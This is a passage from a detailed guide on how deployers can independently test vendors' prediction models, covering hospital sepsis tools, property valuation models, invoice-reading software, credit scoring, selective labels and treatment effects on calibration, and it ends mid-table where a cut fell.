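Outside results also fell short of Epic's in cases other than sepsis. Patel and colleagues collected 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They calculated an average AUC for each tool with at least two studies and compared it with Epic's own figure.

| Tool | Average AUC in outside studies | AUC reported by Epic |
| --- | --- | --- |
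| Patient deterioration | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

These gaps don't prove that Epic exaggerated. Some of the outside studies looked at narrow groups, such as cancer patients, who may be harder to rank because they are more alike. The readmission tool had an AUC of 0.76 at one general hospital and 0.51 among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. Patel and colleagues also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, in which case the true averages would be even lower.

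For any single hospital, the spread of results matters more than the average. At least 93% of the variation in each tool's results reflected real differences between the studies, not chance, so a hospital could easily get worse results than the average.

The comparison covers only discrimination. Patel and colleagues wanted to include calibration, but most of the studies didn't report it. Although the studies covered more than 2 million patients, hospitals still have little published evidence on whether the risks these tools imply are accurate.

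### Should every hospital run its own test?

Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. A good result therefore applies to one place and period. Van Calster and colleagues still want researchers to run external validations, preferably at many sites, because testing at many sites shows how much performance varies.

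In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and keep testing it for as long as it is in use. Even a large test elsewhere can't show that the model currently works at a particular hospital.

The main objection is that small hospitals lack the data and staff. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for adjusting version 2 to local patients. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need seven years to collect that many, and by then the oldest might no longer be relevant. The hospital may also have nobody who can work out from the records which patients had sepsis and when it began.

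This objection is stronger against local adjustment than against local testing. If 3% of those 5,000 encounters involve sepsis, the hospital sees about 150 cases a year. That may be too few to detect small errors or to test separate groups of patients, but it is enough to notice that a model predicts twice as many cases as occur. Small hospitals could also pool their results. The four health systems in the 2026 study each analysed their own patients and shared only the results, so no patient data left any site.

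In 2024, Epic released seismometer, a free, open-source tool that makes the analysis easier. A hospital supplies past scores and outcomes, and the software plots ranking, calibration and alert performance, including for separate groups of patients. The hospital still has to provide reliable outcome labels, which is often the hardest part.

Patel and colleagues recommend running a model silently before staff rely on it. This seems like good advice even for a small hospital, since a few months of silent scoring is a small burden compared with years of bad alerts.

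### What US vendors have to disclose

US hospitals are about to lose a source of information about these tools. The federal government certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These include the tool's intended population, training data, known risks and performance.

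Under these rules, vendors had to report how valid the predictions were in their own test data, but they had to report results from outside data or from the hospital's own patients only "when available", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A vendor whose product nobody else had tested could therefore comply without any outside evidence.

In October 2026 the health department's technology office (ONC) finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes these "model card" requirements, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A model card can still help a hospital decide what to test, for instance by showing that the vendor used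 a different definition of sepsis, even though it can't show whether the scores are calibrated on the hospital's own patients.

The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Vendors may continue to publish the information voluntarily. Hospitals should save copies of the information available now and require the same disclosures in their next contracts.

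## Building a test set the vendor has not seen

A buyer that wants to run its own test will probably start with its archive, because it already has the right answers for old cases. The invoice firm, for example, could run last year's invoices through the software and compare the output with what its clerks recorded. But this test only works if nobody used those invoices to build the model, and the firm can confirm only that it didn't do so itself.

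A vendor may already have trained its model on the data a buyer plans to test it with. If a firm used the vendor's invoice software last year, the vendor may have pooled the firm's corrected invoices with those of other customers and trained the next version on them. A vendor of property software can collect sale prices from public records, the same prices a lender would test against. A language model may have learned the answers to a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from a copy on the web.

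Suppose 1,000 fields in the firm's archive score 98% or more, and the vendor trained its model on 600 of them. The model gets all 600 right but only 93% of the other 400, so its overall error rate is 2.8%, just under the firm's break-even rate of 3%. On new invoices the error rate would be 7%, and the firm would lose an average of a dollar on every check it skipped.

Familiarity isn't always a problem. If the model learned a big supplier's invoice layout from other customers, it will probably read that supplier's invoices well next year too, and the test should reflect that. A test misleads when it gives the software an advantage it won't have in use. That advantage can come from training or from information available during the test that comes close to the answer, which is a common problem in property valuation.

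### When the asking price gives away the answer

Mortgage lenders use automated valuation models (AVMs), programs that estimate a property's market value. A lender can test an AVM by comparing its estimates with sale prices, but a home's asking price becomes public when the seller lists it, and the home usually sells for close to that price.

Zillow, a US property website, estimates the value of more than 110 million homes. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (Firks, 2026), an estate agent's guide, quotes Zillow's accuracy figures from August 2026. The median error was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for other homes, or about $7,000 and $29,000 on a $400,000 home. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, the model uses the asking price once a home is listed, but other homes have no asking price to use. Firks also notes that Zillow calculates the 1.78% figure from the last estimate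 before a home went under contract.

The asking price doesn't explain the whole gap, because a listing also improves the other data. An agent may correct the number of bedrooms or mention a new kitchen that the tax assessor doesn't know about.

An older study, Zillow's *Home Value Estimates*, gives some idea of how much each matters. It covered homes in King County, Washington, that sellers first listed around the start of 2017. Zillow's median error fell from 7.8% before listing to 4.1% afterwards, while the error of its rival Redfin fell from 9.1% to 2.7%. (The two groups of homes were not identical.) Copying the asking price would have given an error of 3.6%. At the time, Zillow used the asking price only to choose among its own estimates when they differed a lot from that price, and it named better facts about the homes as a main reason for its improvement. According to Zillow, Redfin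 based its estimates for listed homes directly on the asking price.

This example comes from Zillow, which was judging a competitor. A seller in South Carolina accidentally listed a home at $129,900,000 instead of $129,900. Redfin's estimate was more than $130 million, and Zillow's was about $120,000. The home sold for $130,000.

A confidence score that is accurate for listed homes can be much too high for unlisted ones. In the Chicago area, 96% of Zillow's recent estimates for listed homes were within 10% of the sale price. In the King County study, only 62% of Zillow's estimates made before listing were that close. The places and years differ, so the exact gap means little. But a lender that refinances mortgages shouldn't rely on the 96%, because most of the homes it deals with aren't for sale.

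A lender that finances purchases, however, can fairly include the asking price in its test, because the AVM will also have it in real use. The lender should also check how accurate the asking price is by itself, since an AVM that mostly repeats it can't show that a home is overpriced.

### Which value to test against

Lenders can choose between three main benchmarks, and each distorts the result in its own way.

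| Benchmark | What the vendor may know | Other distortions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale price, with an estimate made after listing | The asking price, and sometimes the sale price | Covers only homes for sale, which have better data than usual |
| Appraisal for a refinanced mortgage | Usually neither an asking price nor the appraised value | An appraiser's opinion can be wrong |
| Sale price, with an estimate made before listing | Neither price | The home or the market may change before the sale, and homes that never sell are missing |

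Ulch, in *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods*, prefers to test automated valuation models (AVMs) against refinance appraisals. Sale prices are plentiful and reflect what buyers actually paid, but a vendor can look them up and adjust its estimates. Vendors usually can't see appraised values, and a home whose owner is refinancing typically has no asking price for them to draw on. Ulch was writing for Clear Capital, which sells an AVM, so lenders should weigh the argument and not just the recommendation. The argument seems sound on how to keep the test answers from the vendor.

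Appraisals can distort a test of an automated valuation model's (AVM's) stated error ranges because appraisals have errors too. Suppose the standard deviation of errors is 8% for the AVM, exactly as the vendor states, and 6% for the appraisers. If the errors are independent, the differences between AVM and appraisal have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10%, so the AVM would look overconfident even though its stated range is right. Conversely, an appraiser and an AVM that rely on the same nearby sales may make the same mistakes, which would make the AVM look more accurate than it is.

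Estimates from before listing avoid both problems, but they take more work. Nobody knows in advance which homes will sell, so the lender has to store estimates for many that won't. If 2% of homes sell within six months, the lender needs 50,000 estimates to get 1,000 with sales. Zillow had to recover Redfin's old estimates from Google's stored copies of web pages.

Veros, another AVM vendor, announced a paper in 2025 that compares these three kinds of test and argues for choosing between them partly by how lenders use the AVM. For refinancing, the best main test is probably to compare estimates made before homes are listed with their sale prices, because the prices are real and the AVM has the information it would normally have. Refinance appraisals can then be used to check estimates for homes that don't come up for sale.

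### The blind test, step by step

In a blind test, the vendor's system has to answer before it could have learned the true outcome. The steps below mostly follow Clear Capital's *How to Conduct a Bulletproof AVM Test*, but they also work for products other than automated valuation models (AVMs).

1. Choose the products before collecting any outputs, so that every vendor gets the same cases in the same period.
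2. Sample from the cases the product would handle in use. A lender should pick addresses in the areas where it lends, and the invoice firm should include handwritten invoices. Clear Capital suggests more than 1,000 addresses.
3. Withhold the outcomes and anything that hints at them. For a home, the vendor needs only the address and a tracking number.
4. Query the product through its ordinary interface, with the settings that staff will use. Clear Capital prefers this to sending the vendor a spreadsheet, because it gives the vendor less opportunity to tailor the results.
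5. Store every output with its score, the time and the version number. Keep a record of the cases where the product gave no answer.
6. Wait for the outcomes, then match them to the stored scores.

Clear Capital's own version is faster because it uses recent appraisals that the vendor hasn't seen, instead of waiting for new outcomes. But the lender then has to trust that the vendor hasn't seen them, whereas no vendor can have trained on an outcome that doesn't exist yet. Clear Capital also treats comparing confidence scores with accuracy as optional, but a buyer that plans to act on the scores should consider it the main point of the test.

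AVMetrics, a US company that tests AVMs for lenders, runs blind tests on a much larger scale. Its chief executive describes the method in a letter to US regulators (Kennedy, 2023). AVMetrics collects recent sales between unrelated buyers and sellers, removes duplicates and bad addresses, and sends vendors between 750,000 and 1.2 million test records per quarter, without the sale prices. All vendors get the same list of properties at the same time, run their models with the same settings and return their estimates within 48 hours.

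The deadline is too short for vendors to value the homes by hand, but the sales have already happened when they receive the list, and software could quickly look up the prices. AVMetrics therefore has to check whether any model had access to them, which Kennedy says it does in several ways. AVMetrics has also introduced a method that stops models from anchoring on the asking price, and Kennedy says most vendors now consider it fairer.

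Kennedy thinks all but the largest lenders would have to outsource this kind of testing because it requires so much data and technology. AVMetrics sells that service, but the claim is plausible for property, where labels are harder to get than they are for invoices.

### Running the product silently

A buyer can also run a blind test by letting the product score live cases while staff work as before, without seeing its output. Three Boston-area hospitals tested Epic's sepsis model this way. The invoice firm could send each new invoice to the software as it arrives and store the results, while its clerks keep entering every field from the page.

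Silent running has three advantages over a special test file. The cases are the ones the firm gets, including bad scans and suppliers it has never dealt with. The software has only the information available at that moment, whereas an old record may contain details that somebody added later. And since nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes, although some outcomes may go unrecorded for other reasons.

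The firm should turn off any feature that sends corrections back to the vendor, or the software may learn from them during the test. It should also watch for a version change partway through, because the results before and after would describe two different products. The main cost is paying for the software and full manual checks at the same time. A test on invoices may need only a few weeks, but a lender testing predictions of default within a year has to wait at least a year after the last score.

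### Mistakes in the labels

Labels can be wrong too, and this matters most for the high scores that buyers care about. Suppose 98% of 10,000 fields are right, and clerks misjudge 1% of both the right and the wrong fields. They mark 98 of the 9,800 correct fields as wrong and miss 2 of the 200 real errors. The firm therefore counts 296 errors, about a third of which are the clerks' mistakes, and estimates an error rate of about 3% when the true rate is 2%.

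A second clerk could recheck the 296 apparent errors and correct any that were marked wrong by mistake. But if the firm rechecks only those fields, it can only correct the result in the vendor's favour. Clerks who see the software's answer before they check the page may tend to agree with it and miss real errors. If they miss half the errors, a true error rate of 4% looks like 2%, and rechecking the apparent errors won't reveal this. The firm should also recheck a random sample of the fields that clerks marked as right, preferably with the software's answer hidden.

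A sale price can be a bad label even if the record is accurate. Parents may sell a home to their children at a discount, and foreclosed homes generally sell for much less than others. Zillow excludes both kinds of sale because it is trying to estimate full market value. A lender should decide which kinds of sale to exclude before it sees the estimates. Otherwise it may be tempted to drop the sales that make a favoured product look bad.

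### Choosing the best of several products

Buyers often test several products on one holdout set and choose the one that scores best. Its score is usually partly due to luck, so the product may not do as well after purchase as they expect.

Suppose the invoice firm tests five equally good products, each with a true error rate of 4% among the fields that clerks would skip. The firm tests each product on 500 such fields, so each makes 20 errors on average. If the products make their errors independently, the best of the five will typically make only about 15, an error rate of 3%. There is about a 40% chance that at least one product makes fewer than 15 and appears to beat the firm's 3% limit, in which case the firm would buy it and lose money.

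The firm can avoid this problem by choosing the winner on one set of cases and measuring its error rate on another. It could split its holdout in half, or test the winner on next month's invoices. Clear Capital's procedure ends with choosing the leading candidates, so a buyer who follows it should add this second measurement. The same problem arises if the firm tries many thresholds on one holdout, or if a vendor sees its results, adjusts its software and asks to be tested again.

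A firm can test several claims on the same cases if it writes them all down first and allows for their number. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. Under a standard bound, testing 20 claims takes about 1.8 times as many cases as testing one, if the chance that any estimate is too far off is held at 5%. The calculation doesn't cover claims that someone thinks of after looking at the data.

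### Vendors that recognise a test

A vendor may also notice that a customer is testing its product and run the test invoices through a slower, better model or have its staff read them. It could do this even when the outcomes don't exist yet and so can't be copied.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its ad library, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. This gave the regulators too favorable an impression.

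The simplest defence is to disguise the test by mixing the test cases with live work and sending them from the buyer's usual account at the usual pace. Silent running does this automatically.

If the vendor knows about the test, the buyer can resend some of the cases from an ordinary account and compare the answers. If the vendor improved 5% of its answers in the announced test and the buyer resends 50 random cases, the chance that at least one answer differs is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This assumes that the vendor can't recognise the repeats and that the software normally gives the same answer twice. Language models often don't, so the buyer should first measure how much answers vary between two ordinary runs.

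Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger defence for regulators, who often can't hide that they are running an audit. The regulator and the vendor agree on a large set of cases, and the vendor commits to an answer for each. The regulator then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve the answers to a random subset without the vendor learning which ones. To cheat, the vendor has to change answers throughout the large set.

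An experiment tested this on credit card data with a simulated vendor that tried to hide half of the difference in how its model treated men and women. The vendor had to change 38 answers in an ordinary audit and 152 under the new method. If the regulator already knew the true answers to 50 of the cases, its chance of catching the vendor rose from 20% to 36%, so the vendor would still go undetected most of the time.

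The method assumes that the regulator can force the vendor to take part and that the large set resembles the cases in real use. Godinot and colleagues designed it to check whether a yes-or-no model gives favourable answers to different groups at similar rates. They leave continuous outputs, which would include most confidence scores, to future work, so a deployer can't use the method as it stands to test calibration.

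Couteau and colleagues study how a buyer can check a vendor's statistical claim without repeating all the work. In the simplest version, the buyer draws a sample, the vendor evaluates every case in it, and the buyer rechecks a few at random. Suppose the vendor claims that 98% of the invoice firm's high-scoring fields are right, and the firm wants to rule out a true rate of 96% or less. Distinguishing 98% from 96% takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 fields. If the vendor labels all 2,500 and overstates the share of correct fields by two percentage points, at least 50 of its labels must be false. A clerk who rechecks 50 random fields has about a 64% chance of finding a false label, and one who rechecks 150 has about a 95% chance.

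The firm saves most of the labelling but still has to collect the full sample itself. Buyers can avoid that by using artificial cases, but the result then applies only to those cases. Honest disagreement about labels also limits the method. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this problem works only if the gap between the two rates is more than twice the average disagreement. For a gap of two points, the vendor and the clerks must disagree on less than 1% of fields.

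Calibration wasn't the main purpose of this work either, but Couteau and colleagues show how to apply their method to a single score or a fixed range of scores. Rare scores require a stricter tolerance and therefore more cases. The guarantee also assumes that the vendor doesn't change the model after learning which cases are in the test, so the invoice firm should store the software's answers and scores for all 2,500 fields before sending the vendor the list.

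## When the deployer's own decisions hide or change the outcomes

Once the invoice firm trusts its software, its clerks stop checking fields that score 98% or more. The firm bought the software to avoid these checks, but they were also its source of labels. From then on, it learns mainly about errors in the fields its clerks still check. Suppliers report a few errors in the unchecked fields, but they are more likely to complain about being underpaid than overpaid.

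A hospital usually finds out what happened to all its patients, but its treatment decisions can change those outcomes. If doctors treat patients because of a high score and the treatment works, fewer patients fall ill than the score predicted.

Lenders' decisions hide some outcomes, as the firm's do, and can change others, as the hospital's do. A lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It may also cut a borrower's credit limit because the stated risk is high, which can affect whether the borrower defaults.

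### When labelled cases can stand in for the rest

Labels are selective when someone's decision determines which cases get labeled. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias back to a 1983 paper.

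Selective labels don't always spoil a calibration test. Calibration is about cases with the same score, so the test works if the labelled cases at each score are right as often as all cases at that score:

P(Y = 1 | score = p, labelled) = P(Y = 1 | score = p)

This holds if the firm picks fields to check at random, or by score alone. For example, clerks could check every field scored at 70% and a random one in a hundred of those scored at 98%, and still get a fair result for each group.

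The condition can fail if the choice of which fields to check depends on anything else. In the earlier mix of print and handwriting, 1,000 fields score 98%. There are 9 errors in the 900 printed fields and 11 in the 100 handwritten ones, so 2% are wrong overall and the score is calibrated. But the clerks distrust handwriting, so they check all the handwritten fields and only 90 of the printed ones. They find about 12 errors in 190 fields, or 6%, which makes the score look badly overconfident.

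Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated missing outcome labels with a perfectly calibrated model. When labelling depended only on recorded features, the calibration plot stayed correct, but the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.68 if hard cases were more likely to be labelled and rose to 0.91 if easy cases were. When cases with the outcome were half as likely to be labelled as cases without it, the AUC stayed at 0.84, but the model seemed to overstate risk. Among cases that the model correctly gave a 50% risk, only 33% of the labelled ones would have the outcome.

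The correct calibration plot should only partly reassure buyers, because the simulated model made perfect use of every recorded feature. A vendor's score may ignore something the deployer can see, such as handwriting.

### Reject inference in lending

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, once approved 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning at least three months in arrears, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted normally. The gap shows how little a lender's existing borrowers may resemble its applicants as a whole. It doesn't show that Monedo's score was miscalibrated, because a good score would also produce a gap.

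A lender that keeps its acceptance rule mainly needs a score that is calibrated for the people it accepts. It also needs to know how well the score is calibrated for the people it rejects if it wants to lend more widely, or to switch to a vendor whose score would lead it to accept different people. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty that the evaluation data come from the same decision process that the new system is meant to improve.

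For example, suppose a new vendor's model gives 1,000 past applicants a 5% chance of default, and 50 of them would have defaulted if all had received loans. The lender rejected 200 of them because of court judgments for debt, which the new model doesn't use, and 26 of those 200 would have defaulted. The lender sees 24 defaults among the other 800, or 3%, and wrongly concludes that the new model's scores are too pessimistic. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) explains that this bias can arise whenever the lender's old rule used information that affects repayment and that the new model lacks.

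Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. The main methods are:

- Extrapolation: fit a model to the accepted loans and apply it to the rejected applicants.
- Reweighting: group applicants by how likely the lender was to accept them, and let the accepted ones in each group stand in for the rejected ones. If a group has 100 accepted and 300 rejected applicants, each accepted one counts four times.
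- Parcelling: assume that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores, and choose how much more.
- Selection models: estimate the acceptance decision and the repayment together, assuming a particular statistical link between them.
- Outside information: use credit bureau records of how the rejected applicants repaid other lenders.

Extrapolation and reweighting assume that accepted and rejected applicants who look alike in the data would repay equally well. In the example above, the court judgments break this assumption. Parcelling allows for a difference, but somebody has to guess its size. Hand and Henley concluded in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) that knowing the rejected applicants' characteristics doesn't help without additional assumptions. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) states that when acceptance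 depends on the missing outcome itself, even after allowing for the recorded data, reject inference relies entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

Data from a German bank show how much an estimated default rate can depend on these assumptions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the rejected applicants had defaulted, and 61% if all of them had. The repayment records alone are compatible with any rate in that range.

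An earlier study co-written by Bücker used a selection model to try to narrow this range. The method needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the bank's decision. The study used how long applicants had lived at their current address, which Bücker now finds hardly predicted repayment. The model estimated that good borrowers' odds of acceptance were 939 times those of bad borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, but the data were consistent with anything from about 1.6 to 630,000 times.

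None of the bank's 13 characteristics would have worked, nor would any of the six that Bücker tried in 1.8 million applications to the US lender Lending Club. A lender that selects applicants by predicted risk will use any characteristic that helps predict default, so it is hard to find one that predicts default but played no part in the decision.

Few studies can compare reject inference with actual outcomes. Crook and Banasik could, because they had repayment data for nearly everyone who applied for one credit product. A model built on the applicants the lender would normally have accepted had an AUC of 0.793 on such applicants, but 0.782 on all applicants. Reweighting lowered the latter slightly, to 0.777.

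Kozodoi and colleagues had more success in estimating how well a model performs. They filled in the rejected applicants' outcomes at random, using probabilities from an existing score, and averaged over many draws. This cut the typical error in the estimated AUC to 0.011, from 0.123 when rejected applicants were ignored. For a calibration test, however, the method can be circular. Outcomes filled in from the vendor's own score will agree with that score, and if they come from the lender's old score, the test partly measures whether the two scores agree.

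### Checking a random sample

The invoice firm has an easier way out, because it can still look up the right answer for any document it has accepted. Suppose the software accepts 8,000 documents automatically in a month, and the vendor claims that 2% of them contain an error. The firm picks 400 at random, and clerks find 20 with errors. That is an error rate of 5%, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021,

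or about two percentage points either way. The true rate is probably between 3% and 7%, so the claim of 2% looks wrong. If it were right, the clerks would have found about 8 errors, and the chance of finding 20 or more would be well below one in a thousand.

A random number generator should pick the documents, because clerks may choose ones that look odd or are quick to check. The audit should continue as long as the firm uses the software, since a good result in March is weak evidence about a version released in June.

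The firm may also want an error rate for all its documents, including the 2,000 that scored too low for automatic acceptance. Clerks check all of those and find errors in 300. Adding up all the checks gives 320 errors in 2,400 documents, or 13%. This is far too high, because the clerks checked the low-scoring documents at 20 times the rate of the others.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the firm being more likely to check some documents than others. Each checked document counts as 1/π documents, where π is the probability that the firm would check it. The estimated error rate is the weighted number of errors divided by the weighted number of checked documents.

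| | Accepted automatically | Sent to clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Checked | 400 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a check (π) | 5% | 100% |
| Weight (1/π) | 20 | 1 |
| Errors found | 20 | 300 |
| Estimated errors | 400 | 300 |

The estimate is 700 errors in 10,000 documents, or 7%. Weighting also corrects the estimate in the handwriting example if the clerks picked the 90 printed fields at random. Each of those fields counts ten times, so the estimate returns to 20 errors in 1,000.

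Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If the firm checked only 80 of the 8,000 accepted documents, each would count 100 times, and a single error would move the estimated error rate for accepted documents by 1.25 percentage points. Weighting also can't correct for cases that had no chance of being checked, because the sample includes none of them.

For a lender, an equivalent audit would mean approving some loans at random, as Monedo did. This gives good data, but it is expensive if two-thirds of the loans go bad, and borrowers who can't repay suffer too. A lender could keep the loans small and give applicants just below its cut-off a higher chance of approval than the riskiest ones, then weight the results to correct for the unequal chances. It would still learn nothing directly about applicants it considers too risky to include.

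### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a complication, and 200 would have it if nobody were treated. The doctors see the scores and treat all 1,000. Treatment halves the risk, so only 100 patients have the complication. The observed rate is 10%, so the scores look twice as high as they should be, even though they were accurate for untreated patients.

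A random audit wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every label is correct. The hospital might then wrongly lower the score to 10%. If doctors decide that a 10% risk doesn't justify treatment, 200 patients in the next group of 1,000 will have the complication.

The vendor therefore has to state what treatment its calibration claim assumes. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs the risk without treatment, while a manager planning beds needs the risk under the hospital's usual care. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) points out that there is no need to remove the effect of treatment if the model predicts risk under usual care and patients in the test get that care.

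*Treatment use in prognostic model research* describes a model that helps doctors decide who should take statins to prevent heart disease. The treatment affects the results when researchers test the model on people who started statins because of their predicted risk. Similarly, a phone company might offer discounts to customers with a high predicted chance of leaving, and then find that fewer of them left than predicted. The invoice firm doesn't have this problem, because checking a field doesn't change whether the software read it correctly.

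Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated a model that correctly predicted patients' risk without treatment. Half of the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome, and high-risk patients were more likely to receive it. When the researchers ignored the treatment, they counted only 76% as many events as the model predicted. Leaving out the treated patients raised this to about 100%, but it removed many of the high-risk patients, whose scores matter most for decisions about treatment.

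### Estimating outcomes under a fixed treatment

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, propose a way to estimate what would have happened if every patient had followed the same treatment plan, such as never receiving the treatment. To test predictions of untreated risk, a hospital would:

1. follow each patient from the time of the prediction, and stop counting if the patient starts treatment
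2. estimate each patient's chance of having remained untreated up to that point, using the patient's medical history
3. weight the untreated patients by the inverse of that chance
4. compare the weighted outcome rate with the average prediction, both overall and in groups with similar predictions

Suppose again that 1,000 patients have a score of 20%. This time, 500 of them have low blood pressure, which the score doesn't use. Without treatment, their risk is 30% and the risk for the other 500 is 10%. Doctors treat 80% of the patients with low blood pressure and 20% of the others.

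That leaves 100 untreated patients with low blood pressure, 30 of whom have the complication, and 400 other untreated patients, 40 of whom have it. The complication rate among all 500 untreated patients is therefore 70/500, or 14%, so the score looks too high even though the hospital left out everyone who got the treatment. With weighting, each untreated patient with low blood pressure counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, and each of the others counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. This gives 150 + 50 = 200 complications among 1,000 patients, or 20%, which matches the score.

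The hospital doesn't need to see inside the vendor's model for this, but it does need good treatment records. The method also makes several assumptions:

- The data include everything that affects both the treatment decision and the outcome. (Keogh and van Geloven call this exchangeability.) If the hospital hadn't recorded blood pressure, its estimate would have stayed at 14%.
- The outcome of a patient who followed the plan is the outcome that the plan would have produced for that patient. This is called consistency, and it requires a clear definition of what counts as treatment.
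- Every kind of patient had some chance of following the plan. This is called positivity, and it fails if doctors treat everyone above a certain risk.
- The model that estimates the chance of remaining untreated is correct.

Weighting can fail badly. Pajouheshnia and colleagues tried a simpler version of it in a simulation where nearly all patients with a risk above 18% got the treatment. The ratio of observed to predicted events was about right on average, but it varied so much between simulated data sets that a single test would have been almost useless. In another simulation, treatment depended on a strong risk factor that was missing from the data. The predictions were right on average, so the ratio should have been about 100%, but weighting gave only 38%. Ignoring the treatment gave 76%.

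Keogh and van Geloven's own simulations are more encouraging. When the assumptions held, their method correctly found an accurate model to be calibrated, while testing only the patients who stayed untreated wrongly suggested a fault. When they broke assumptions, their method was still the less biased of the two in 58 of 64 comparisons.

They also applied it to data on 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the risk that a patient would die or become too ill to stay on the list within three years. The average prediction was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The estimated number of events was 98% of the predicted number without a transplant and 106% with one. But without a transplant, low predicted risks tended to be too low and high ones too high, and a hospital that checked only the overall ratio would have missed this.

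### Silent running and withheld alerts

If the hospital runs the model silently, without showing staff its scores, the scores can't affect treatment. Doctors will still treat patients on their own judgement, so this test measures risk under usual care, not risk without treatment. The hospital can run this test only before the product goes live.

Withholding alerts during the test is easy to justify while nobody knows whether they help patients, but harder afterwards. The hospital should decide in advance who may look at the results during the test and what would end it early. If the model repeatedly identifies dying patients whom the staff have missed, the hospital shouldn't keep withholding alerts just to complete the sample.

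After launch, a hospital can withhold a random share of the alerts and compare the scores with what happens to those patients. Corbin and colleagues propose this for software that advises doctors not to order blood tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, nobody learns what the skipped tests would have shown, so only the harder cases have known results. In simulations with Stanford hospital data, this made the AUC look up to 20% lower than it was, which might have led a hospital to abandon a good product. Withholding some alerts at random and weighting those cases recovered the true AUC.

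When a hospital withholds an alert about a blood test, the usual harm is an unnecessary test. Withholding an alert about a dangerous condition can do much more harm. To estimate a 20% risk to within two percentage points, a hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 1,500 patients. If an alert would have halved their risk, about 150 of them would have a complication that the alert could have prevented.

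An ethics board would probably not approve withholding an alert that is known to work. It might approve a smaller trial if the benefit is uncertain, or withholding alerts only for patients just above the alert threshold, who probably have the least to gain. A hospital that can't introduce the product everywhere at once could also choose at random which wards get it first. The other wards would provide the comparison, and no patient would lose an alert they would otherwise have had.

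### What more data can fix

More data reduces random error. If the invoice firm checks 1,600 accepted documents instead of 400, its margin of error falls from about two percentage points to one. More data also helps with weighting if some kinds of case are present but rare in the labelled data.

A larger sample doesn't fix a biased choice of cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that an error rate measured on selectively labelled cases may miss the true rate however large the sample is. At the German bank, 4.2% of the accepted borrowers defaulted, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A hundred times as many applications would cut that margin to 0.06 points. But if the bank accepted the same share of applicants, the default rate for all applicants could still be anywhere from about 2% to 61%.

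Only outcomes from the missing group, or assumptions about it, can narrow that range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops a method for choosing which missing outcomes to collect first, based on how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. The invoice firm would naturally start with the documents it accepts automatically, since it has no other reliable source of labels for them.

Adding more patients won't correct for the effect of treatment either. If a hospital treats everyone, a larger study will measure the 10% complication rate more precisely but won't get any closer to the untreated risk of 20%. If the hospital leaves some patients untreated but doesn't record their blood pressure, the estimate from a larger study will converge on 14%. In that case, the hospital should start recording blood pressure before it enrolls more patients.

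## Tests for stated probabilities

Suppose the invoice firm tests a product that gives every field one of three confidence scores. The firm picks 2,000 fields at random from its own invoices, and its clerks label them.

| Score | Fields | Right | Share right | Errors expected | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
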